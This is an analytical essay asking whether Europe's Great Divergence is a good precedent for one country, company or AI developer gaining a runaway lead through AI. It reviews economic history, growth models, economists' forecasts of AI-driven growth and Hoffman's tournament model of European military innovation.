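# What the Great Divergence can and cannot show about compounding advantage in AI

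## What was the Great Divergence, and why is it compared with AI?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the process by which Western Europe became much richer and more powerful than the rest of Eurasia. Scholars date its start anywhere from before 1700 to about 1800. By 1914 a handful of European states and their former settler colonies were far richer and better armed than almost everyone else. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this as a precedent. Europe in 1500 was one of several advanced regions, but it pulled ahead, and its lead grew until it was overwhelming. These writers suggest that a company, a country or an AI system with a modest head start could do the same. Whether that follows depends on what made Europe's lead grow and whether anything similar applies to AI.

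### Europe's rise

Around the year 1000, the richest place in Eurasia, and probably in the world, was the region around Kaifeng, the capital of China under the Northern Song dynasty. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) estimates that Britain's income per head was less than half of Kaifeng's. By about 1400, China's richest region was the Yangzi Delta, which was about as rich as Italy, the richest part of Europe, while Britain was still a backwater. Around 1500, European sailors opened sea routes around Africa to Asia and across the Atlantic to the Americas. *Accounting for the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2021) treats this as a turning point within Europe, after which first the Netherlands and later Britain pulled ahead of the rest of the continent.

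European power overseas grew much faster than European incomes. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman gives the share of the world's land under European control as 35 percent in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. Both figures include Europe itself, which is 8 percent of the land, and former colonies that had already won independence, so the 1914 figure includes the United States. Hoffman took the figures from an earlier historian who gave no source, and then recalculated them. His calculation supported the 1914 figure. For 1800 he got 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of their claimed territory in the Americas and Russian Asia Europeans really controlled. Even the low figure supports his point that Europeans held a third of the world's land when the Industrial Revolution had barely started in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe.

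Industrialisation then widened the gap in income. According to *Why Europe?* (Hoffman, 2026), new spinning machines cut the British price of cotton yarn by 93 percent between 1785 and 1825. Over the following century, sustained growth spread to much of north-western Europe, the United States and Japan, while many other economies lagged behind. Income per head in the Yangzi Delta was already about half the Dutch level by the 1820s. The delta was about 75 percent richer than China as a whole, so average Chinese income was less than a third of the Dutch level.

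The British growth behind the Great Divergence was slow. On Broadberry and Zhai's figures, British output per head rose by 0.34 percent a year between the 1690s and the 1830s, or about 60 percent over 140 years. It then rose by 1.11 percent a year until the 1860s. Meanwhile, income per head in the Yangzi Delta fell as population outgrew the supply of farmland. Part of the gap therefore came from Chinese decline, which compounding European advantages alone cannot explain.

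Historians disagree about when the gap opened. The older view is that Europe had been pulling ahead since 1500, if not since 1300, and that the Industrial Revolution only sped this up. Kenneth Pomeranz, whose book *The Great Divergence* (2000) gave the event its name, argued instead that the Yangzi Delta was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800, and that coal and colonies then put Europe ahead. He had little systematic data. Economic historians have since reconstructed output per head from sources such as customs accounts, parish registers and Chinese local gazetteers, and their results fall between the two positions. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, found that by 1750 the gap was already too wide to be explained by differences between Chinese regions. Broadberry and Zhai put the start at around 1700, and Pomeranz himself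 now accepts an eighteenth-century date. The Chinese figures are the least certain. Some critics hold that the surviving records cannot settle the question at all, to which van Zanden and Ma (2017), in *What Makes Maddison Right*, replied that such work aims at better estimates, not final ones. An eighteenth-century start seems most likely. But the upward trend in north-western Europe goes back to the Black Death of the fourteenth century, so as a precedent the case points to slow accumulation rather than to the kind of trigger that a sudden break after 1800 would suggest.

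### Two different claims about AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI, if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, will lead to a second Great Divergence, in which countries that quickly build and use it outgrow the rest.

Their evidence is mixed. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, the second-largest investor, although Chinese public spending, estimated at $56 billion in 2025, narrows the gap. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI in May 2025, according to a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the total. The models were much closer in capability. The economists cite a Microsoft report of November 2025, which found that seven countries had a model among the top 200 and that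 the best model from seventh-placed Israel was only 11 months behind the American frontier (the most capable models at the time). Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1 percent, partly because of a lack of electricity.

The Council of Economic Advisers never quite answers its own question, and it is not neutral, since its paper also sets out the administration's programme for American dominance in AI. The paper's history is a little dated. It ties the Great Divergence to the Industrial Revolution and cites Pomeranz's 2000 book, but Pomeranz has since revised his dating of the divergence. Still, whether average incomes in different countries will move apart is a sensible and precise question.

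Writers on AI risk ask instead whether a single company, state or AI system could come to dominate all the others, including rivals that are nearly as advanced. The argument usually starts from a compounding advantage, or "snowballing", in which a lead itself helps to produce a larger lead. A gap can also widen without compounding, because the leader happens to be better governed or because those behind are in decline, as the Yangzi Delta was.

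In AI, the feedback loop most of these writers have in mind is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, so whoever has the best ones can expect to improve fastest. Technology diffusion, the spread of a technique from its developers to others by purchase, imitation, migration or theft, usually narrows the lead. If the loop widened the lead faster than diffusion narrowed it for long enough, the leader might reach what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Writers differ about how a leader could get there. Tom Davidson argues that one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, while others point to the conquistadors, who brought down large empires with small forces.

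Either of these claims could come true without the other, though they are easy to confuse because the same historical episode seems to illustrate both. Several rich countries might share the frontier for decades while the poorest fall far behind, which would be a second Great Divergence without anyone controlling the world. Or one AI developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage before the effects appeared in national income statistics.

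The evidence also bears differently on the two claims. For the claim about countries, the most relevant figure from the Council of Economic Advisers is the 1 percent of use in low-income countries. That figure has almost no bearing on whether one developer could overpower the next best, which depends on the 11-month gap and how much a leader could do with it. The Council's economists also set aside artificial general intelligence, a system able to perform all the intellectual tasks that humans can, although they mention economist Robin Hanson's estimate that machines able to do every human task could raise growth to 45 percent a year. Most of the worry about domination concerns something like that case, which the Council's figures were not meant to address.

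### When a precedent counts as evidence

In an argument from analogy, we observe that two cases are alike in certain respects and infer that a further feature of the first, or something like it, is also present in the second. It is hard to say what makes one such argument better than another. Counting the resemblances is not enough, because many are irrelevant to the conclusion.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard, which Paul Bartha reviews in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). She required that the two cases have some observable likeness, that the shared features be causally connected in the first case to the feature the argument carries over, and that nobody has shown an essential part of that causal connection to be missing from the second case. Bartha's own approach, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), is similar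 but allows more kinds of connection. The argument needs a clear link in the first case between the known similarities and the conclusion ("prior association") and some reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the second ("potential for generalization"), and it fails if the cases are known to differ at a critical point.

The theory of heat is an example. Physicists learned a great deal about how heat moves through a body by treating it as a flowing fluid. Then they discovered that the total amount of heat can change, whereas in the theory of fluid flow the total amount of fluid stays the same. Conservation was central to that theory, so in Hesse's view the analogy was no longer acceptable, whatever other resemblances remained.

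By this test, the Great Divergence supports a conclusion about AI only to the extent that the cause at work in Europe is also at work in AI. Bartha thinks Hesse's insistence on causes is too restrictive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a good counterexample. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that lightning, too, would be attracted by metal points. His inference was correct, though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. But Franklin had a long list of correlated properties to go on, and he could propose an experiment to check his answer. The Great Divergence happened only once and can't be rerun, so without a causal explanation it provides very little basis for conclusions about AI.

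Historians disagree about what caused the Great Divergence, which complicates the comparison with AI. Pomeranz stressed coal and colonies. Hoffman rejects colonialism as the explanation for economic growth and points to secure property rights, capable states, innovative cities, skilled workers and the ideas of the Scientific Revolution. He has a separate theory of conquest, based on the rivalry of Europe's rulers. Not all of the proposed causes compound. Hoffman counts north-western Europe's distance from the steppes of Eurasia among the ultimate causes of growth. That distance may have been a lasting advantage, but it did not increase as Europe got richer.

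How much this matters depends on what the analogy is used to show. A rough parallel is enough to justify investigating a hypothesis, which is all the Council's question about countries requires. But someone who uses the precedent to argue that a small lead in AI will probably end in one actor's domination has to show that the same mechanism operates in AI.

Four differences between the cases could stop it from doing so. One is that AI is easier to copy. Anyone who wanted a British spinning machine had to build or buy one and find people who could run it, while a trained AI model is a file that can be duplicated. This could help rivals who get hold of the file, but the leader can also run as many copies as its hardware allows.

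Another difference is how united the actors are. European conquest was the work of Portuguese, Dutch, French and British ventures that competed and often fought, and the lead changed hands. The Dutch were ahead in the early seventeenth century, but by 1780 their merchant fleet had less carrying capacity than either the French or the British fleet. A company, or many copies of one AI system, might act together in a way that Europeans never did.

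The two cases also differ in timescale. Europe's lead grew over centuries, by fractions of a percent a year, whereas observers of AI measure the gaps in months. A faster process gives those behind less time to react, but it may also give the leader less time to use its lead before losing it.

The last difficulty is that people choose the Great Divergence as an example because they know how it ended. China was smelting iron with coke in the eleventh century, and well before 1400 its shipyards were building larger and more seaworthy vessels than the best in Europe. Its richest region had more than twice Britain's income per head. That lead did not compound, and any fair sample of early leads would have to include it.

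## When does a small lead grow into a large one?

Arithmetic cannot explain why China's early lead faded and Europe's later one grew, but it does show that a lead can reinforce itself only if an economy's size raises its growth rate.

### Three patterns of growth

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's relative advantage lasts indefinitely but does not compound. Suppose one economy produces eight times as much as another and both grow by 2 percent a year. After 35 years, both economies and the absolute gap between them have doubled, but the ratio is still eight to one.

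If one economy grows by 1.0 percent a year and another by 0.2 percent, then after 200 years the first is 7.3 times its original size and the second 1.5 times. The ratio between them has grown about fivefold, though hardly anyone would notice the difference in a single year. Britain's growth during the Great Divergence was roughly this slow. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry attributes the country's success more to resilience than to speed, since its economy had few periods of decline.

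None of this requires a compounding advantage. The faster-growing economy may even start behind, as Britain did, and by the beginning of the twentieth century the United States had overtaken Britain in turn.

In the simplest version of superexponential growth, by contrast, the lead itself makes the leader grow faster. Output after t years is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant that both economies share. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take a leader with an output of 2, growing at 2 percent a year, and a follower with an output of 1, growing at 1 percent:

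| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1.00 | 1.0% | 2 to 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 to 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 to 1 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 51 to 1 |

Most of the widening comes in the last nine years. In the first 25 years, it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary unequal growth.

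*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses AI research using a more general equation, in which the yearly increase is proportional to current size raised to some power r. The ratio between two economies widens only if r is above 1, meaning that doubling an economy's size more than doubles what it adds each year (the table has r = 2). If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays fixed. If r is below 1, the lead shrinks in relative terms. If r is 0, for example, both economies add the same amount each year, so a 2-to-1 lead has become 12 to 11 by the time each has added 10.

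In the table's example, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, which is impossible. Ord takes such a date as a sign that something outside the model has to take over before then, although the curve may fit well over an enormous range of growth up to that point. A lead can also widen without an infinite endpoint. If the yearly increase is proportional to A log A, where A is current size, output grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. If two economies start at 4 and 2 on such a path, the leader's output is always the square of the follower's, so when the follower reaches 100 the leader is at 10,000.

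Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. Unless it shrinks towards zero, growth cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvement in each round. Ord expects a superexponential phase to end once the loop cannot get any shorter. He is writing about AI research, but in a whole economy the loop also includes building factories and power stations, so it would probably stop shortening sooner.

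### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson applied this arithmetic to countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asked whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone.

He assumes that growth would become superexponential after artificial general intelligence arrives. At present a rich economy can build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output to reinvest.

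Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that a feedback loop sped up growth for most of history: more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. The early figures are rough, though the upward trend is clear enough. The loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began having fewer children. Since then, income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year. AI could restore the loop by doing the work that additional people would have done. Davidson concluded that growth above 30 percent a year was plausible this century but far from certain.

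Much depends on which kind of work AI automates. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a similar ordering for progress in AI itself, putting the chance that a feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress unaided at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements, but they suggest that chip production, which needs the most physical industry, is the loop most likely to sustain accelerating progress.

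If countries did not trade, the largest economy would outgrow the others. When the United States and Britain trade extensively, however, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so if it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. On Davidson's account, a country therefore needs more than half of world output for its lead to grow. It could then pull away even without trading, which would let it hold out for trade terms that preserved its lead.

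Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and says that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. He applies the eightfold increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because multiplying the current 25 percent share by eight would give 200 percent. The ratio would rise from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, giving the United States 8 parts out of 11, or 73 percent. For China, with about 20 percent of world output, the ratio would rise from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, or two-thirds of the total. Britain's own ratio rose from 1 to 99 to 8 to 92, a factor of 8.6. Using that factor would give the United States 74 percent, so rounding it to eight makes little difference.

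The comparison is weaker than the arithmetic. Davidson places the rise "during the industrial revolution", but his figures cover four centuries, over which Britain's output grew only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world's. At that pace the United States would take two centuries to go from a quarter of world output to half.

Size cannot have driven Britain's rise either, because China's economy was many times larger. If both had followed the superexponential formula with the same k, China would have pulled further ahead. Britain's rise shows that a country's share can grow a great deal, but not that a large economy's size makes it grow faster, which is what Davidson's argument depends on.

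A group of allies could cross the threshold sooner. Forethought's listed shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent. But a bare majority would remain a small lead for decades. Suppose one bloc has 51 percent of world output and the other 49 percent, both start out growing at about 2 percent a year, and both follow the formula. After 40 years the larger bloc is only 1.2 times the size of the smaller. The ratio reaches 3 to 1 after 48 years, when the larger bloc is growing at close to 100 percent a year. So a very small lead becomes a large one only near the endpoint, where the formula is least trustworthy. Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years, or grow about 41 percent a year, before one country produced the vast majority of it.

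A country that depends on foreign suppliers would lose output if it stopped trading with them. No country can produce advanced computer chips by itself. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output before trade ended would still have more than half afterward, and if its output was doubling every year, it would make up the loss in under two years. He thinks countries are more likely to decouple gradually, or to strike a trade deal under the threat of decoupling.

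This argument is weakest in assuming that everyone would lose equally. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it while the rest of the world lost only half, the two sides would end up the same size. The rest of the world would still have ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of the most advanced chips. To stay ahead, a leader would need either a share of world output well above half or suppliers inside its own bloc.

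Members of a bloc would also have to worry that it could later split. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of the economy can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer not to form a bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

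Growth has to level off eventually, and then those behind could catch up. A leader might prevent this by being the first to take resources that nobody owns, above all sunlight, nearly all of which misses the earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources. The objection he takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He thinks the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent such copying.

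### The economists' dispute over explosive growth

The argument requires growth to accelerate enormously, and most economists do not expect that. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with strong track records. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year around both 2030 and 2050. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under that scenario was still only 3.5 percent a year, a rate at which an economy takes 20 years to double. The AI experts' median forecast was 5.3 percent.

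Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI would not settle their disagreement. The most common reason economists gave for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers, which took decades after their arrival to have a measurable effect on productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

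A deeper reason is that some tasks may resist automation and hold back everything else. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls these "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The machine can do a calculation instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have guessed that American growth would stay at 2 percent. Probably few would have. The lesson may not carry over to AI, because deciding what to calculate is the kind of task that AI developers now hope to automate.

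Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of weak links, in which the scarcest task limits total output. If machines could perform some set of tasks in unlimited quantity, and those tasks now account for a share s of output, total output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Here σ measures how easily plenty in one task makes up for scarcity in another. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, unlimited automation of a third of the economy, roughly all cognitive work, would raise output by less than a fifth. Output would rise by half with σ at 0.5 and more than triple with σ at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure for future AI.

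The same logic applies close to full automation. If machines could do unlimited amounts of 95 percent of tasks and people had to do the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining work, such as caring for a dementia patient or running a kindergarten classroom. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is half a percent a year. A leader in that position would have a much larger economy than before but no runaway growth.

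They also simulate future growth. If automation continues at the pace of American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. For the next 75 years, that path looks the same whether or not machines eventually take over every task, so growth statistics alone would give little warning of an explosion. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth is close to 10 percent by 2040 and, unless some essential tasks always need people, becomes infinite around 2060. The numbers are preliminary. In a critical blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports 13 percent for 2040 in the fastest scenario but forecasts at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will come sooner.

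Other economists think even the fast scenario is too generous. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 percent, because many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for a machine to learn from. The paper itself argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having people check what AI produces. Acemoglu's estimate covers the near term, however, and is of little use for predicting the effects of machines that could do nearly everything.

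Standard growth theory supports the optimists in that case. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that standard models consistently produce explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. They still put the odds of explosive growth from such AI at only about even, because regulation or physical limits might prevent it.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 percent automated. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Ord gives a simplified version of the reasoning. Research normally slows down because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and good ideas get harder to find. But when AI does the research, more efficient software also enlarges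 the workforce, because the same chips can do more work. If λ is how much a larger workforce helps and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, then the power r in Ord's equation is 1 + λ − β, and progress is superexponential if λ is greater than β.

Ord doubts the infinite endpoint, which comes partly from the habit of giving such equations a fixed power. He also notes that such models describe the efficiency of AI labour, so they probably understate what smarter AI could do. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree that removing every weak link leads to an explosion. The two groups disagree about how quickly the last tasks will be automated, and the pace of past automation is a poor guide to that if AI can itself speed up the process.

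How far one country could pull ahead depends greatly on how fast it grows. Suppose the rest of the world grows at 2.5 percent a year. If the United States grew at 3.5 percent, the median economist's forecast under rapid AI progress, it would take about 113 years to go from a quarter of world output to half. At 10 percent it would take 16 years, even without superexponential growth, provided that other countries didn't adopt the same technology.

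## Which of Europe's advantages fed on themselves?

Economic historians have offered many explanations for Europe's rise, but only some involve a compounding advantage. An advantage compounds when it creates a feedback loop, in which each gain makes the next one easier. A windfall, such as a rich coalfield, raises income once, while a standing advantage, such as a sheltered position, can help for centuries without growing.

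### Four explanations of Europe's growth

Pomeranz explains the divergence mostly by windfalls. Britain had coal close to its growing towns, whereas China's richest region had none nearby. In a 2016 review of Hoffman, Jari Eloranta calls this a classic argument and thinks Hoffman gives natural resources too little weight. The Americas also sent Britain cotton, sugar and timber, which would otherwise have taken up millions of acres at home. These gains eased a shortage of land but did not lead to further windfalls. Coal's advantage did feed on itself to a small extent, because the earliest steam engines pumped water out of coal mines and so made their own fuel cheaper.

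Robert Allen's explanation starts from an advantage Britain already had. Wages in eighteenth-century Britain were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour could pay for itself there when it would have lost money in most other countries. British engineers then kept improving the machines. As steam engines came to need less coal, they became worth using where coal was expensive, so the progress that Britain's advantage had started gradually reduced that advantage.

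Joel Mokyr describes a feedback loop in "useful knowledge", meaning both an understanding of nature and the techniques that draw on it. A better understanding suggests new techniques, and new techniques, such as better lenses, help people understand more. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) models a similar process, in which people make new goods by combining or modifying earlier ones. Ten goods make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the goods more than quadruples the pairs to try. Such a loop starts slowly, which would fit an early divergence. In *Two Paths to Prosperity*, Mokyr, Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini now argue that Europe and China parted ways much earlier than the seventeenth century, according to Gaddo's (2026) review of the same name. But knowledge travels, so this loop helps everyone who can read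 the books and hire the inventors. That makes it a better explanation for a region's lead than for a single country's.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson describe a political feedback loop. In Britain and the Netherlands, Atlantic trade enriched merchants outside the royal circle. They used their wealth to press for limits on royal power and for secure property rights, which encouraged more trade. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled the trade, so the profits strengthened the monarchs. The loop therefore depended on how much power kings already had when Atlantic trade began.

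According to Hoffman, inequality can give rulers of lagging countries a reason to neglect education, and the resulting differences in economic performance can persist for decades. This holds those countries back without speeding up the leader.

The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *All of the Currently Live Theories*, points out that these explanations are not mutually exclusive, and that Europe may have needed most of them at once, along with a great deal of luck. A feedback loop may need a windfall to start, or a standing advantage to keep it from being interrupted.

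### Hoffman's tournament

Unlike these four explanations, Hoffman's theory of conquest is mainly about war. He describes its mechanism precisely enough for us to check whether it compounds.

Gunpowder came from China, and Japanese, Ottoman and Indian armies all used it expertly. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, argues that constant rivalry, a common explanation for Europe's lead, is not enough to explain it. He points out that eighteenth-century India also had constant war and a busy market in weapons, but its armies took most of their innovations from the West. He therefore wanted a model in which only some rivalries improve weapons.

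He begins with the incentives of kings. The major European powers spent 40 to 80 percent of their budgets directly on the military. A king who won a war enjoyed the glory, while his subjects bore most of the cost. Losing was fairly safe for him too, because no major monarch lost his throne through defeat in a foreign war between 1500 and 1790. Two kings also couldn't easily settle a quarrel by dividing the prize, because glory could only be won by fighting.

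In the tournament model, two rulers compete for a prize worth P. Any ruler who enters pays a fixed cost b to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. Ruler i then chooses an amount of resources, zᵢ, at a cost of cᵢ per unit. This cost is largely political, because higher taxes provoke revolts and resistance from elites. If both rulers fight, ruler i wins with probability zᵢ/(z₁ + z₂), so the expected gain is:

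P × zᵢ/(z₁ + z₂) − cᵢzᵢ − b

Each ruler goes on adding resources until one more unit would cost as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. Together they then use P/(c₁ + c₂) units, and ruler i's chance of winning is 1 − cᵢ/(c₁ + c₂). If ruler 1 has the lower cost, ruler 2 expects to gain P × (c₁/(c₁ + c₂))² − b. Ruler 2 fights only if that is at least zero, which is the same as requiring:

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

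Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and ruler 1's cost per unit is 1. The outcome depends on ruler 2's cost:

| | Ruler 2's cost is 1.5 | Ruler 2's cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest prize for which both fight | 62.5 | 160 |
| Do both fight? | Yes | No, ruler 2 stays out |
| Units of resources used in war | 40 | 0 |
| Ruler 1's chance of taking the prize | 60% | 100% |
| Ruler 1's expected gain | 26 | 90 |
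| Ruler 2's expected gain | 6 | 0 |

Ruler 1 is much better off with a rival too weak to fight, but rivalry also improves the weapons. Hoffman argues that before 1800 most military progress came from learning by doing, as armies fought and kept what had worked. He treats each unit spent on war as one random draw at an innovation. In his 2015 book, he compares this to drawing straws of different lengths, where the longest becomes the new state of the art. Two evenly matched rulers make many draws. With costs of 1 and 1.5 they make 40 in a reign, while with costs of 1 and 3 they make none, so learning stops.

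Some progress did come from deliberate research. The British navy experimented for decades with copper plating to protect its hulls from shipworm, and did not solve the last problem, rusting iron fittings, until the 1780s. Hoffman thinks such research became the main source of progress only after 1800.

### How the group pulled ahead

In the basic model, each new pair of rulers starts with the best weapons from the previous reign, whichever side invented them. This idealisation is fairly close to what happened in Europe. In the sixteenth century, the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V tried and failed to stop Nuremberg's gunsmiths from selling firearms to his enemy, the king of France. His son, Philip II of Spain, hired gunners from Flanders, France and Germany. Armies and navies that lost a war copied whatever had beaten them.

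Because rulers in the model copy each other's weapons, none starts a reign better armed than the neighbour. Ruler 1 wins 60 percent of the time in both the first reign and the tenth, because the advantage comes from cheaper taxation, which copying does not change. Over the same ten reigns, both rulers' lead grows over anyone outside the tournament who fights less or cannot get their weapons.

Hoffman then relaxes the assumption that rulers copy each other freely. He uses a number f, between 0 and 1, for how much a ruler learns from the other side's spending. In the example, ruler 1 uses 24 units and ruler 2 uses 16. If f is 1, both successors benefit from all 40 draws. If f is 0.5, ruler 1's successor benefits from 24 + 8 = 32 draws and ruler 2's from 16 + 12 = 28. If f is 0, they benefit from only 24 and 16. Harder copying therefore opens a gap between neighbours, but it also slows both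 down. A region where rivals copy freely will outpace one where they cannot, even if both regions fight equally often and spend the same amount.

Copying between Europe and Asia was slow. European rulers exported guns and experts as far as China, but many innovations required a whole team of skilled workers. In the eighteenth century, a Swiss founder in French service perfected a way of boring more accurate cannon out of solid metal. When Spain asked for the technique, he arranged to bring such a team, with heavy penalties for any who quit. Moving them to India or China would have been much harder. Hoffman calculates that when Europeans fought in Asia, their lead could shrink as Asian armies learned from them, but would not disappear as long as f was below 1 and the Europeans could raise resources at least as cheaply as their opponents.

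A large technological lead inside Europe might even have ended the tournament. Suppose ruler 1's weapons in the example became 50 percent more effective and ruler 2 could not copy them. In the model, better weapons act like cheaper resources, so ruler 1's cost would in effect fall from 1 to 0.67. Both rulers would then fight only if the prize were worth at least 106. It is worth 100, so ruler 2 would stay at home and neither side would learn anything more.

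Progress in the model also never speeds up by itself. Suppose the limits of knowledge are fixed, and possible innovations are spread evenly between zero and that limit. The best of 40 draws will on average get 97.6 percent of the way to the limit. That rises to 98.8 percent after a second reign, with 80 draws in total, and 99.2 percent after a third. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how fast real progress was, but any fixed limit eventually stops progress. Mounted archery was over two thousand years old and had little room left for improvement, whereas guns were new.

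In Hoffman's most favourable case, every innovation raises the limit by as much as it advances the technology. Each reign then adds the same amount as the one before, which corresponds to r = 0 in Ord's equation. Even in this case, the number of draws depends only on the value of the prize and the cost of raising resources. Better guns win more wars against outsiders, but in the model they do not increase the number of draws. Hoffman considers fixed limits more realistic until the eighteenth century, when advances in science and engineering began to raise them. If he is right, the loop that Mokyr describes kept military progress going when the gains from learning by doing would otherwise have dwindled.

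Conquest also helped pay for further conquest, a loop the basic model leaves out because it assumes that rulers enjoy the prize rather than reinvest it. The British East India Company gained control of the rich Ganges plain and persuaded local elites to accept higher taxes by giving them a market in land. It used the money to hire away the best officers and troops of its Indian rivals, and went on to take much of the subcontinent. This was a compounding advantage in the full sense, and a single organisation held it. But the Company relied on weapons and methods that European states had developed by fighting one another, and it began with a base in a country where, according to Hoffman, local rulers struggled to raise taxes.

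### The evidence from Europe and Asia

Hoffman reduces the model to four conditions for improving gunpowder weapons through learning by doing:

1. Rulers fight often.
2. They spend heavily on their wars.
3. They rely mainly on gunpowder weapons, not older ones.
4. They can easily adopt innovations, including those of their enemies.

He argues that western Europe met all four throughout the period from 1500 to 1800, and that nowhere else in Eurasia did. The rest of Eurasia fell short in different ways:

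| Place | What was missing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China | Wars in which guns were useful, and high taxes | Officials sought European guns and gunmakers |
| Japan after about 1600 | War | Innovation stopped |
| India in the eighteenth century | Money, since local elites held on to it | Armies adopted European weapons but invented few |
| Ottoman Empire | High taxes, and a focus on guns instead of cavalry and galleys | It fell behind from the late seventeenth century |
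| Russia before the late seventeenth century | A focus on guns, since its main enemies on land were Tatar horsemen | It later imported western experts and won more wars |

China was at war with foreign enemies 56 percent of the time between 1500 and 1799, compared with 52 percent for France, 53 percent for England and 81 percent for Spain. Without its wars against nomads, the Chinese figure falls to 3 percent. The nomads had no cities to besiege and could ride off into the steppe, where an army with cannon would run out of food. Until at least the seventeenth century, mounted archers like their own were the best weapon against them, so Chinese rulers had little reason to spend much on guns.

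Europeans also paid much more for war. In 1776 central governments collected about 7 grams of silver per head in China, 61 in France and 180 in England. Britain may have spent as much as 28 percent of its national income on the military in the eighteenth century, compared with about 5 percent for the United States at the end of the Cold War.

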